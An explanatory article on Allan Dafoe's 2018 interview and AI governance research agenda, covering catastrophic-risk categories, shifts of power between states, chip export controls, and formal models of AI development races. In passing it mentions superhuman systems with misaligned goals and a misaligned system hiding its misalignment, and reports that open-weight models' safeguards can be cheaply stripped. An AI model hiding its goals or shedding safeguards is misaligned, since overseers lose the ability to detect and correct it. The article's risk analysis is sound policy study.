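# Allan Dafoe's "Global Politics and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2018)

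## What is the 2018 interview, and how does it relate to Dafoe's research agenda?

"Global Politics and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" is an interview with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who in 2018 directed the Governance of AI Program (GovAI) at the University of Oxford. Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs* conducted the interview and published it in volume 72, number 1 (pages 121–126). Its subject is AI governance, which means both the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence and the study of them. In the interview, Dafoe refers to his long report *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which states his views more fully.

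Many citations date the interview to 2018, but *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives 2019, and the journal held its launch event for the issue in February of that year. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also lists the piece as an article under Dafoe's name alone, which may be why people often take it for an essay. The Journal of International Affairs issue, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, appears to be mostly about jobs, with pieces on gig work, labour markets and farm machinery factories in Argentina. Dafoe's is one of the few pieces about AI and world politics.

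Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the notice for a talk he gave at Stanford that January, describes him as an assistant professor at Yale who had studied the causes of the liberal peace (the tendency of liberal democracies not to fight one another) and the role of reputation and honour in starting wars. At Oxford he worked in the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-run prospects and the catastrophes that might cut them short. GovAI, a small group within the institute, reported five full-time researchers in its 2018 annual report and listed the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. The group took the name Centre for the Governance of AI and later became an independent non-profit. Dafoe, who spent 2018 studying how governments and AI companies ought to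 behave, later joined one of those companies, Google DeepMind, where he directs frontier safety and governance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*.

### The first answer

The journal's editors say the conversation covers the AI governance problem, its risks and challenges, and what governments and the private sector should each do to set up a comprehensive framework. They first ask what makes AI distinctive from a political or international point of view and how it can be governed adequately. The introduction and the start of Dafoe's reply are free to read on the online library vLex, but the rest requires a subscription.

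Dafoe begins by defining AI as the study of machines capable of sophisticated information processing. The resulting systems let people automate human skills in prediction and decision-making, improve on them, or apply them on a larger scale. Nearly every kind of work involves prediction and decisions, so a machine that does them well is not limited to one industry. Dafoe therefore compares AI to electricity, the internal combustion engine and the microprocessor. Each is a general purpose technology, meaning one that changes many parts of the economy, society and the military. Dafoe also uses this term for AI in the agenda.

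He then says that if technical progress in AI had stopped on the day of the interview, the capabilities that already existed would still create major governance challenges. He had made much the same argument that May on a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, where he said that the technology of the day, combined with more data and more sensors, was enough to pose serious political dangers. The argument is useful for an audience of diplomats and economists because it doesn't depend on a forecast, so even a reader who thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy can accept it. But he soon goes further, saying that how people build and use advanced AI "will be the defining development of the 21st century".

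In the interview, Dafoe says AI is hard to govern because it is strategically important, its applications are diverse, and nobody knows how it will develop. His research agenda explains these reasons at greater length. In it, he argues that governments might take control of AI merely because they believe it could bring military or economic power. He also worries that outsiders may be unable to tell a dangerous military system from a harmless commercial one, since the two may share their development and training. The uncertainty is as much about how suddenly new abilities will arrive as about which will arrive first. He adds in the interview that clear successes in governing technology are rare in history, and that the precedents may not transfer well to AI.

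At this point Dafoe refers the reader to the agenda. He says good governance has to take account of AI's technical landscape and political effects, beginning with inequality. Those are two of the three headings under which the agenda groups its questions.

### The agenda

Dafoe finished a first draft of the research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. It is more than fifty pages long, compared with six for the interview. He wrote it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already give priority to extreme stakes. Many of them are in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The journal that published the interview had a broader and less committed readership.

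Its central concept is transformative AI, meaning advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Some writers apply "transformative" to anything that reorganises an industry, and others only to changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe deliberately chose a definition between the two. He reasons that a loose definition lets researchers join the wider conversation about AI but may distract them from the largest effects. A strict one risks overlooking large effects that start small, such as those of the first steam engines, which wouldn't have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them.

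Dafoe illustrates the field's purpose by asking the reader to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could have superhuman systems within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. In this scenario, nobody knows which ability will come first, how to build the system safely, or who should decide on its release. For Dafoe, the AI governance problem is how to be ready for that situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. The neighbouring field of AI safety deals with the technical question of how to build the systems, while governance deals with the surrounding people and institutions, including whether they have the incentives, time and training to act well.

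He then names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance could move power away from the public and make a dictatorship very hard to remove.
- War between great powers, possibly nuclear. A state might attack early because it fears a rival's coming advantage, or a crisis might escalate faster than people can manage.
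- Superhuman systems whose goals don't fully match human values. In the worst case this ends in human extinction, and Dafoe thinks it much likelier if laboratories and countries are racing.
- Value erosion from competition. Even with no war, tyrant or rogue machine, everyone might keep having to give up what they care about in order to stay competitive.

Value erosion differs from the other three risks because it has no villain and no moment of disaster. But all four are externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, which is why Dafoe thinks institutions are the remedy. He makes the strong claim that the right institutions are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. The "necessary" half is easier to accept. Later in the agenda, he lays out a range of views on how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. On the easy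 view, safety adds 1 to 10% to the cost of developing a system; on the medium view, it adds 10 to 100%; on the hard view, it costs more than everything else put together, and the task is like landing on the moon without a single test launch. If the hard view is right, good institutions could give engineers more time, but the engineers might still fail.

Dafoe groups the questions into three clusters, which he explains by comparing them to parts of planning a new city. The technical landscape covers what is possible and at what cost, much as city planners need to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the people with a stake and how they might harm one another or learn to cooperate, as a city's developers, residents and businesses might. AI ideal governance covers the laws, norms and infrastructure that people would choose if they could agree, which is the city's master plan.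 In the Stanford talk seven months earlier, the corresponding cluster was called "AI governance" and, according to CISAC, covered what options were available and what to work towards. By August, the emphasis had moved from the available options to the arrangement people would ideally want.

One example shows how a technical question can decide a political one. Dafoe wants to know whether many abilities will arrive together or one at a time, and a footnote gives a toy model. Suppose progress depends on three inputs, X, Y and Z (computing power, data and algorithms, say), and equals whichever is smallest:

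f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

If Y and Z are at 1 and X is at 0, progress is 0. Raising X to 1 makes progress jump to 1, because X was the bottleneck. If X and Y are both at 0 and Z is at 1, then Z is an "overhang", a reserve that has no effect until X and Y rise too. If progress works this way, you can infer little from a long quiet period about what comes next. Dafoe admits that if abilities do come all at once, much of the work he proposes on their likely order would be wasted. He also notes the counterargument that progress in AI, as in most technology, has tended to be gradual, uneven and spread across many places.

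The two texts differ in tone as well as length. In his first answer in the interview, Dafoe says flatly that advanced AI will define the century, while in the agenda's introduction he writes only that it "may be the most important global issue". The agenda is more technical and more careful about AI's importance, but it is far more alarming about the dangers. Its abstract alone mentions reinforced totalitarianism, strategic instability and a race that sacrifices safety. Dafoe also begins the agenda with abilities that nobody has built yet, rather than the existing ones he starts from in the interview.

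### The forecast

In the introduction to the agenda, Dafoe reports that AI experts see about a 10% chance within a decade, and about 25% within two, of AI that could transform welfare, wealth or power on a scale comparable to the nuclear or even the industrial revolution. But a footnote shows that these figures are the median respondent's estimates of when AI will be better than all humans at all tasks, taken from a survey of machine learning researchers that Dafoe co-authored. AI could upend the balance of power long before it met that much higher standard, so if the researchers were right, the chances of the transformation described in the main text should have been greater than 10% and 25%.

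Dafoe doesn't give the numbers much weight. In the same footnote, he warns that they are not especially reliable, because the respondents had no record of giving accurate probabilities and were not experts in forecasting or in the broad course of AI development. His informal impression was that more careful methods gave similar dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent estimates, from an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert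 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their date was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Dafoe's figure was 25% by about 2038. The two numbers are nearly the same, despite eight years of very fast progress between them. The panel's target was easier in some ways, since it left out physical work and didn't require AI to beat every human. But the cost limit and the need for the panel to agree made it harder, so the comparison is only rough.

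The panel may underestimate how fast AI is improving. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported a time of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was 18 minutes short of the forecast with seven months remaining.

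The panel's answers fit Dafoe's comparison with electricity fairly well. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be on the level of electricity, a 24% chance that it would be on the level of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be on the level of the rise of humans. That adds up to a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's.

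### Objections to the agenda

Much of the agenda is a list of questions, with little guidance for a newcomer on which to work on. Dafoe concedes most of this in the preface. He warns that reading the agenda can feel like facing a "firehose", calls it neither concise nor comprehensive, and says it is one introduction to the field among others. He deliberately left out a ranking because, he writes, he could advise any given person, but a research community should spread itself over many problems according to skill and interest. That is a fair answer about priorities, but a weaker one for readers who wanted more argument. The passages where Dafoe commits to a model or a scale, like the one on the cost of safety, are more useful than the pages of questions around them.

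Dafoe writes much more about extinction and tyranny than about ordinary harms, which can also look narrow. He says in the preface that he doesn't mean to imply that extreme dangers are probable, or even that they are the most important ones. He focuses on risks more than opportunities because risks often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people care more about avoiding losses than making gains. He focuses on extreme risks in particular because his intended readers care about them. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a machine learning audience, he lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that anyone who attends to a risk must think it likely.

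This is reasonable, but the rest of the agenda is less neutral than the preface. Dafoe says in the abstract that the consequences could plausibly "dwarf other global concerns", and in the introduction that AI is likely to become superhuman at most important tasks this century. A reader could understandably conclude that he does think the extreme risks matter most.

Tallberg and colleagues raise a different problem. They class the agenda with the dominant, outcome-based approach to AI governance, in which researchers identify a danger or a possible benefit and then look for rules that would reduce the danger or bring about the benefit. They want more attention to procedure, including who gets a say in making the rules and on what authority. They also find that research on global AI governance has mostly described new rules or advised policymakers, and they call for empirical work that explains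 why particular rules emerge, whose interests they serve and how far power determines the outcome. Such work would have many cases to study. They cite a Council of Europe count of initiatives to govern AI between 2015 and 2021, which found 166 launched by international organisations and 154 by national authorities.

The label mostly fits. Dafoe asks how to elicit and combine people's values, and what humanity would want if it understood itself better, but mainly because the answers would help the transition to advanced AI go well. For Tallberg and colleagues, the legitimacy of rules depends partly on whether the affected public had a voice, and a company's guidelines may lack the authority of a legislature's even if the wording is identical.

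## How could advanced AI shift power between and within states?

Whether the public gets a voice in the rules for AI depends partly on how much power it still has. In the agenda, Dafoe argues that advanced AI could change how much power the public has, move wealth between countries, and upset the military balance. He makes these claims in short paragraphs with questions attached and leaves much of the reasoning to the reader.

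Dafoe added to this analysis in a 2022 chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which looks at AI through three "lenses", each grouping it with older inventions. As a general purpose technology, AI belongs with steam and electricity, which made whole economies richer while ruining some groups within them. As an information technology, it belongs with the printing press, the telegraph and radio, which changed who could watch, persuade and command whom. As an intelligence technology, it belongs with anything that helps people or organisations solve problems, from the abacus to markets, bureaucracies and the general staff of an army. Unlike an abacus, a general staff may have aims that its government doesn't share. Dafoe thinks the intelligence lens is the least developed in the literature but arguably shows AI's most important effects.

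### Rulers and citizens

A dictator who wants to crush a protest needs people to carry out the order, and soldiers sometimes refuse. In the agenda, Dafoe calls the consent of officers and troops one of the historical checks on leaders, and autonomous weapons could remove it. Surveillance could also let a state break up an opposition group before it could protest, by working out people's intentions and friendships from search queries, emails, phone locations and faces.

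In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe compares autonomous weapons to the telegraph and radio, which took away much of the independence of ambassadors and ship captains by letting their superiors give orders from afar. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that autocracies are attracted to handing some military decisions to algorithms because they don't trust their own people.

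The argument is stronger for soldiers than for the other people a ruler depends on. A dictator with robot troops still needs engineers to maintain them, and the robots could be hacked. If the systems are capable enough, machines with the wrong goals may threaten the ruler as disloyal officers once did. Still, a few hundred engineers are easier to pay and watch than a hundred thousand conscripts, so I expect most of the danger to remain.

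Dafoe wrote more broadly in 2022 that technology has favoured workers and liberal institutions over the past two centuries, but arguably only because economies and armies needed them. If machines can do the work and the fighting, ordinary people lose much of their bargaining power.

AI could also help citizens. In the agenda, Dafoe imagines personal advisers that make it easier to follow politics, and tools that help scattered people act together. In an election where the candidate with the most votes wins, a vote for a third party is usually wasted unless many others vote the same way. A voter could tell an AI system, "I'll vote for this party if 40% of the electorate agrees to", and the system could collect such promises until there were enough. Dafoe also suggests that encryption could let the police search data for evidence of a crime without seeing the rest of the data.

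In 2018 Dafoe thought that good AI political advisers for citizens might require nearly human-level AI. In that case, they would arrive later than the AI tools that help rulers. Chatbots that can explain a bill or compare party manifestos have since become common. But they help citizens only if they give honest advice, and the company or government that runs a chatbot can bias its answers. By 2022 Dafoe thought it was too early to say with confidence whether AI would strengthen, weaken or transform the state.

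### Dominant firms and AI nationalism

Training a large model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little. Customers also bring data, which improve the product and attract more customers. Dafoe warned in the agenda that a few firms might therefore capture most of the value from AI services worldwide. Countries without such firms already worried about missing the most rewarding part of the world economy. He thought they might turn to "AI nationalism", spending heavily to build their own AI companies and keep talent at home. As early examples of states trying to capture more of the profits, he cited China's exclusion of Google and Facebook and the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google.

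The 2022 chapter adds that information is hard to keep secret, which pushes the other way. Staff can leak files, and merely knowing that something is possible can help a competitor catch up. Digital services can also spread their benefits widely even when they concentrate income, since a billionaire mostly uses the same navigation apps and social media as someone on a median wage.

Chinese open-weight models are a good test of both ideas. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer publishes its trained numerical parameters. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses were increasingly adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and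 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

This counts against the oligopoly prediction, at least for now, because a company that can run a good model on its own machines doesn't have to pay what the leading firms charge. It fits AI nationalism much better. The committees say that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. The low prices may not last, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing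 has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

Two Republican chairmen wrote the report to argue for restrictions, so their account of Beijing's motives deserves some caution. They also propose nationalist remedies, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

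Within countries, Dafoe expected owners of capital to gain more than workers. Labour's share of national income was already falling in 2018, and he thought the growth of dominant firms was a plausible cause. He thought AI would probably push the share down further, which would increase inequality because capital is distributed much less equally than wages. Because the share was already falling, a further drop wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

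### Military power and preventive war

In the agenda, Dafoe lists several features of international security that AI could change, including the offense-defense balance (how easy it is to attack compared with defending) and the security of nuclear retaliation (whether a country could still strike back after a surprise attack). AI could also speed up crises, a danger he compared in 2022 to "flash crashes" in financial markets, where enormous sums can vanish in minutes.

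Dafoe also says, in a single sentence, that a shift in power could tempt a state into preventive war. To illustrate the argument, suppose countries A and B dispute a region worth 100, and nearly all of that value lies several years in the future. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 60 to 40.

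Now suppose B is about to finish an AI system that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.2. War will then be worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to B, so B will refuse any settlement that gives it less. A can therefore get at most 30 by waiting, but it can get 50 by attacking today. B could promise to keep to the 60–40 split, but A has little reason to trust a promise that B will soon be strong enough to break.

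More generally, A does better by attacking when

(chance of winning now − chance of winning later) × value of the prize > total cost of war to both sides

In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is 20. If B's system would cut A's chance only to 0.5, the left side would be 10 and the two countries could reach a peaceful deal.

A's fear matters as well as B's actual progress. Say A thinks B's system will work with probability *q*, and that nothing will change if it fails. Waiting is then worth at most 30*q* + 70(1 − *q*), which drops below 50 once *q* exceeds one half. A could therefore start a war over a system that would never have worked. Horowitz points out that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to measure than the construction of an aircraft carrier, which leads countries to assume the worst.

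Nuclear weapons normally prevent this kind of war by making it ruinous. If war cost each side 100, no change in the odds could make an attack worthwhile. But if AI helped A find and destroy B's missiles before launch, A's expected cost would fall, and an attack could become worthwhile again. The example simplifies war, however. It assumes that an attack would settle the dispute for good, but B's researchers and code might survive, allowing B to rebuild. It also assumes that power would shift suddenly. If B needed decades to catch up, A would collect much of the region's value first and would have time to respond.

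### From open research to national security

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to keep the technology away from that rival, which is a much milder option than war. This would have been difficult in 2018, because researchers published their basic work to earn recognition, and what companies kept private was mostly applications of existing techniques. Dafoe wrote that this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a strategic asset. States might then take control of research, close it to outsiders or treat it as a matter of national security. He expected security to dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic policy on AI once AI gave a strategic military benefit.

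Security has shaped US policy on chips most clearly. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule addressed this gap on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't escape the rule by spreading its Chinese customers across several sites.

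According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, justifies the rule on national security grounds, which makes it a very clear case of securitization.

But US policy hasn't moved steadily in that direction. In January 2026, the government published conditions for licensed chip exports to China in the Federal Register (2026). An exporter could ship up to half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to US customers. Trade diplomacy also affects the policy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November, President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed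 some restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

The government has also done less to close AI research than to restrict hardware. The November rule removed an export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Companies have closed off some research themselves, but that may not last long. The House committees describe Anthropic's Mythos Preview as "deemed too dangerous for general release". Five months later, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits at a comparable level. The committees add that anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can remove such a model's safeguards.

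### How quickly would power shift?

Dafoe has helped make the case that military power will shift slowly. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity changed war and concluded that a general purpose technology has its largest military effects after decades. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, after factories had replaced their central engines with a separate motor for each machine. Armies and navies gained from many separate uses, such as searchlights, electrical control of guns and wireless, and indirectly from more productive factories. To exploit all of these, a military needed a strong civilian electrical industry.

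Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904 and made good electric mines, but it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. When it fought Germany at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia's general backwardness might explain this, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, a narrower technology. Russia came much closer to Britain here, and its best submarines matched foreign ones. The comparison is clever, but it's one case, and they admit that it may not generalise.

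If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the wait could last until around the 2050s. Governments would then have far more time to adapt than in the preventive war example.

Horowitz also compares AI to electricity and thinks that using an invention well matters more than inventing it. Britain built the first aircraft carrier but saw it mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, he expects it to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between countries. If the most important systems are purely military, such as programs that coordinate a whole battle, he expects rivals to struggle to copy them, and the first country to adopt them could gain a large advantage. Ding and Dafoe dispute that the spread of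 commercial AI would narrow the gaps, because buying a technology like electricity doesn't by itself put it to use throughout an army.

Open-weight models suggest that whether access to AI is enough to gain power depends on the use. For cyber-operations, it may be nearly enough. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Hackers don't need an industrial base or a new military doctrine, but an army that wants to use AI in its logistics, intelligence and command still has to retrain people and reorganise units.

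AI may also take effect faster than electricity did. Much of electricity's delay came about because people had to redesign factories and train engineers, and AI could do some of that work itself. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that technology adoption may be getting faster, and in 2022 Dafoe wrote that AI would probably transform politics and the economy more quickly than most earlier general purpose technologies did.

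Their theory also gives Washington a reason to be less alarmed about Chinese models. If national power comes from wide civilian use, American companies that build cheap models into their products may be strengthening the United States, no matter who trained the models. Relying on foreign suppliers is still risky. Russia imported its high-voltage transformers and couldn't make its own when war cut off the supply. A downloaded model, however, keeps working after the supplier cuts off its customers, though they wouldn't get the next version.

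## Why might states and companies race, and would racing make AI less safe?

Even if AI shifts power as slowly as electricity did, governments and companies can't know that in advance, so they may hurry to get ahead. In the agenda, Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains. Two countries that electrify their homes both benefit no matter who finishes first, but if they are preparing for war, it matters whose weapons are better. Being ahead in advanced AI could matter in the same way to states that want military superiority and companies that hope to dominate a market.

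Dafoe thinks safety may depend above all on how cautious developers are before they deploy a powerful system. Caution takes time because developers have to test the system, work out why it fails and perhaps train it again. If being first brings a large advantage, each developer will do less of this than it should. Dafoe expects the same pressure to weaken transparency, accountability and democracy.

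Racing can make AI less safe even if no company is reckless. A company that waits six months bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the people its system might harm are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Its caution may also achieve nothing if a rival releases a dangerous system in the meantime. Racing can also draw money and staff away from safety. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled companies racing towards artificial general intelligence, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that the central trade-off in their model is that a company can't spend on safety what it spends on moving faster.

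### Can anyone refuse to compete?

In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe studied whether a government's choice to leave a dangerous technology alone would last, and he returned to the subject in a later podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He says that scholars who study inventions up close tend to see people making choices, while those who study whole centuries see trends that nobody chose. He attributes these trends to military and economic competition. Critics of technological determinism (the view that technology drives history) have long argued that a new technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group that uses the technology gains an advantage, and the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

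Dafoe's main example is Japan. He says the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and that Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from America with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. After some 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a new regime that set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

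The example also shows that a country can hold out for a long time. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, points out that the sea protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have feared invasion much sooner. Oceans offer less protection against AI, since software crosses them easily. Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined in the modern era, but he thinks warnings about losing ground to an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

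Competition also rewards some kinds of safety. A steamship with a faulty boiler is no use in a war, and Dafoe says that an AI assistant has to be reasonably safe to be a good product. Researchers who worried about advanced AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He suggests that without these researchers the technique might have been delayed by only about two years, because companies needed it anyway. He would rather put extra effort into problems that the market won't solve in time, such as a misaligned system that can hide its misalignment.

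### A model of the race

The agenda cites a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much each team minds the other winning. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

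Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin *d*. The leader then chooses

safety = *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

To see why, imagine that the leader picks safety *s*. The rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. The rival stops trying to overtake when the two are equal:

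*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d* / *e*

With *e* = 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the leader might prefer safety of 0.6. But the rival could then win with safety of just under 0.5, which is better for it than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader has to cut its safety, the rival cuts again, and they stop only when the leader reaches 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. With a margin of 0.4, the leader can keep safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

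This leaves both teams worse off. With the margin of 0.1, the leader's expected value is 0.2 and the rival's is 0.1. If the rival had let the leader build a completely safe AI, the leader's would have been 1 and the rival's 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

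| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every version of the model, the race is safest when no team knows how strong it or its rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close could each lose the race by being careful. This complicates the case for AI companies being open about their progress, although at this level of enmity full openness is still safer than each team knowing only about itself.

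The percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, more safety always means a lower score, only the winner's AI can cause harm, and there is no prize for coming second. The teams dislike one another equally and can't make an agreement. In practice, some safety work makes a system more useful, and several companies can succeed in the same market. The pressure to cut corners weakens as these assumptions become less accurate.

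### Do close races carry the most risk?

Dafoe calls it a "plausible and important proposition" that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but he asks whether it is robust. He cites Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004) as a model of a race that is most intense when the racers are far apart. In the model, two companies repeatedly try to innovate, each choosing how much effort to make. A company invests when it is well ahead, to secure a lasting lead, and when it is behind, to stop its rival from pulling further ahead.

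Hörner's model is about effort, and a company can work harder without skipping any tests, so it doesn't directly contradict Armstrong and colleagues. But it casts doubt on the hope that a leader with a comfortable margin will relax. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader uses its margin to be more careful, while Hörner's leader tries to increase the margin.

Dafoe later studied this problem with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a GovAI paper on when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state won't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the older model. But if they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will cut corners to have a chance of winning, and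 the shared risk falls if it catches up.

This complicates the case for export controls on AI chips. In the model, putting a hostile rival far behind may make it give up on risky shortcuts, but putting it slightly behind may encourage them. A government would need to know how far behind its rival is and how much the rival hates losing, and both are hard to measure.

### Safety research and risk compensation

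Better safety techniques make caution easier, but Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether such breakthroughs will always lead to safer AI systems. Dafoe is one of the model's five creators. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* begins its explanation with risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seatbelts and cycle helmets still do good on balance, but drivers and cyclists, unlike AI developers in a race, aren't usually trying to beat a rival.

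Suppose an AI system with a performance of 50 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and one with a performance of 70 has a 20% chance. A breakthrough then halves both risks. If companies stay at 50, the risk drops to 5%. If competition pushes them to 70, the risk is 10% again, so the breakthrough has improved performance but not safety.

However, companies can't always speed up. Some may find further performance too expensive, and in that case a safety breakthrough always reduces the risk. Oddly, this means safety research may help most when companies are careless, because careless companies are already going as fast as they can. When companies are fairly careful, a small breakthrough may not reduce the risk at all, and only a large one is sure to.

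Total risk can even rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it would require restrictive assumptions. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research enables more powerful systems. Training on human feedback arguably did this by helping to turn language models into products people wanted to use.

### How hard is safety?

How much racing matters depends on how much time and money safety takes, and the agenda's easy, medium and hard views differ on this. Suppose a system takes 20 months to build, and its developer is three months ahead of a rival that ignores safety. If safety increases the build time by the same percentage as the cost, the delay on the easy view is at most two months, and the developer keeps its lead. On the medium view, the delay is 2 to 20 months, so the developer will usually have to choose between being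 careful and being first. On the hard view, the delay is more than 20 months, so a three-month lead makes almost no difference.

Racing probably makes the most difference if AI safety is moderately difficult. If safety is easy, even hurried developers will mostly do the necessary safety work, and if it is close to impossible, even a company with no rivals might fail.

Dafoe divides people who hold the medium view into three groups. The first thinks companies already have an incentive to make their systems safe, just as builders have an incentive to keep their bridges from falling down. The second expects lawsuits, regulation and angry customers to correct companies' incentives after a few accidents. Dafoe notes that this assumes recoverable accidents will happen before any unrecoverable ones. The third expects humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons.

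Pessimists think that profit, power and overconfidence will keep developers from being patient enough to make AI safe. Dafoe finds this view most plausible if careless development gives no early warning, and if a team needs a long time with the finished system to make it safe. For example, a team might succeed if it had two years, but have almost no chance otherwise. Dafoe also lists "We don't know" as a separate answer, and he doesn't choose among the answers.

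### Is it an arms race?

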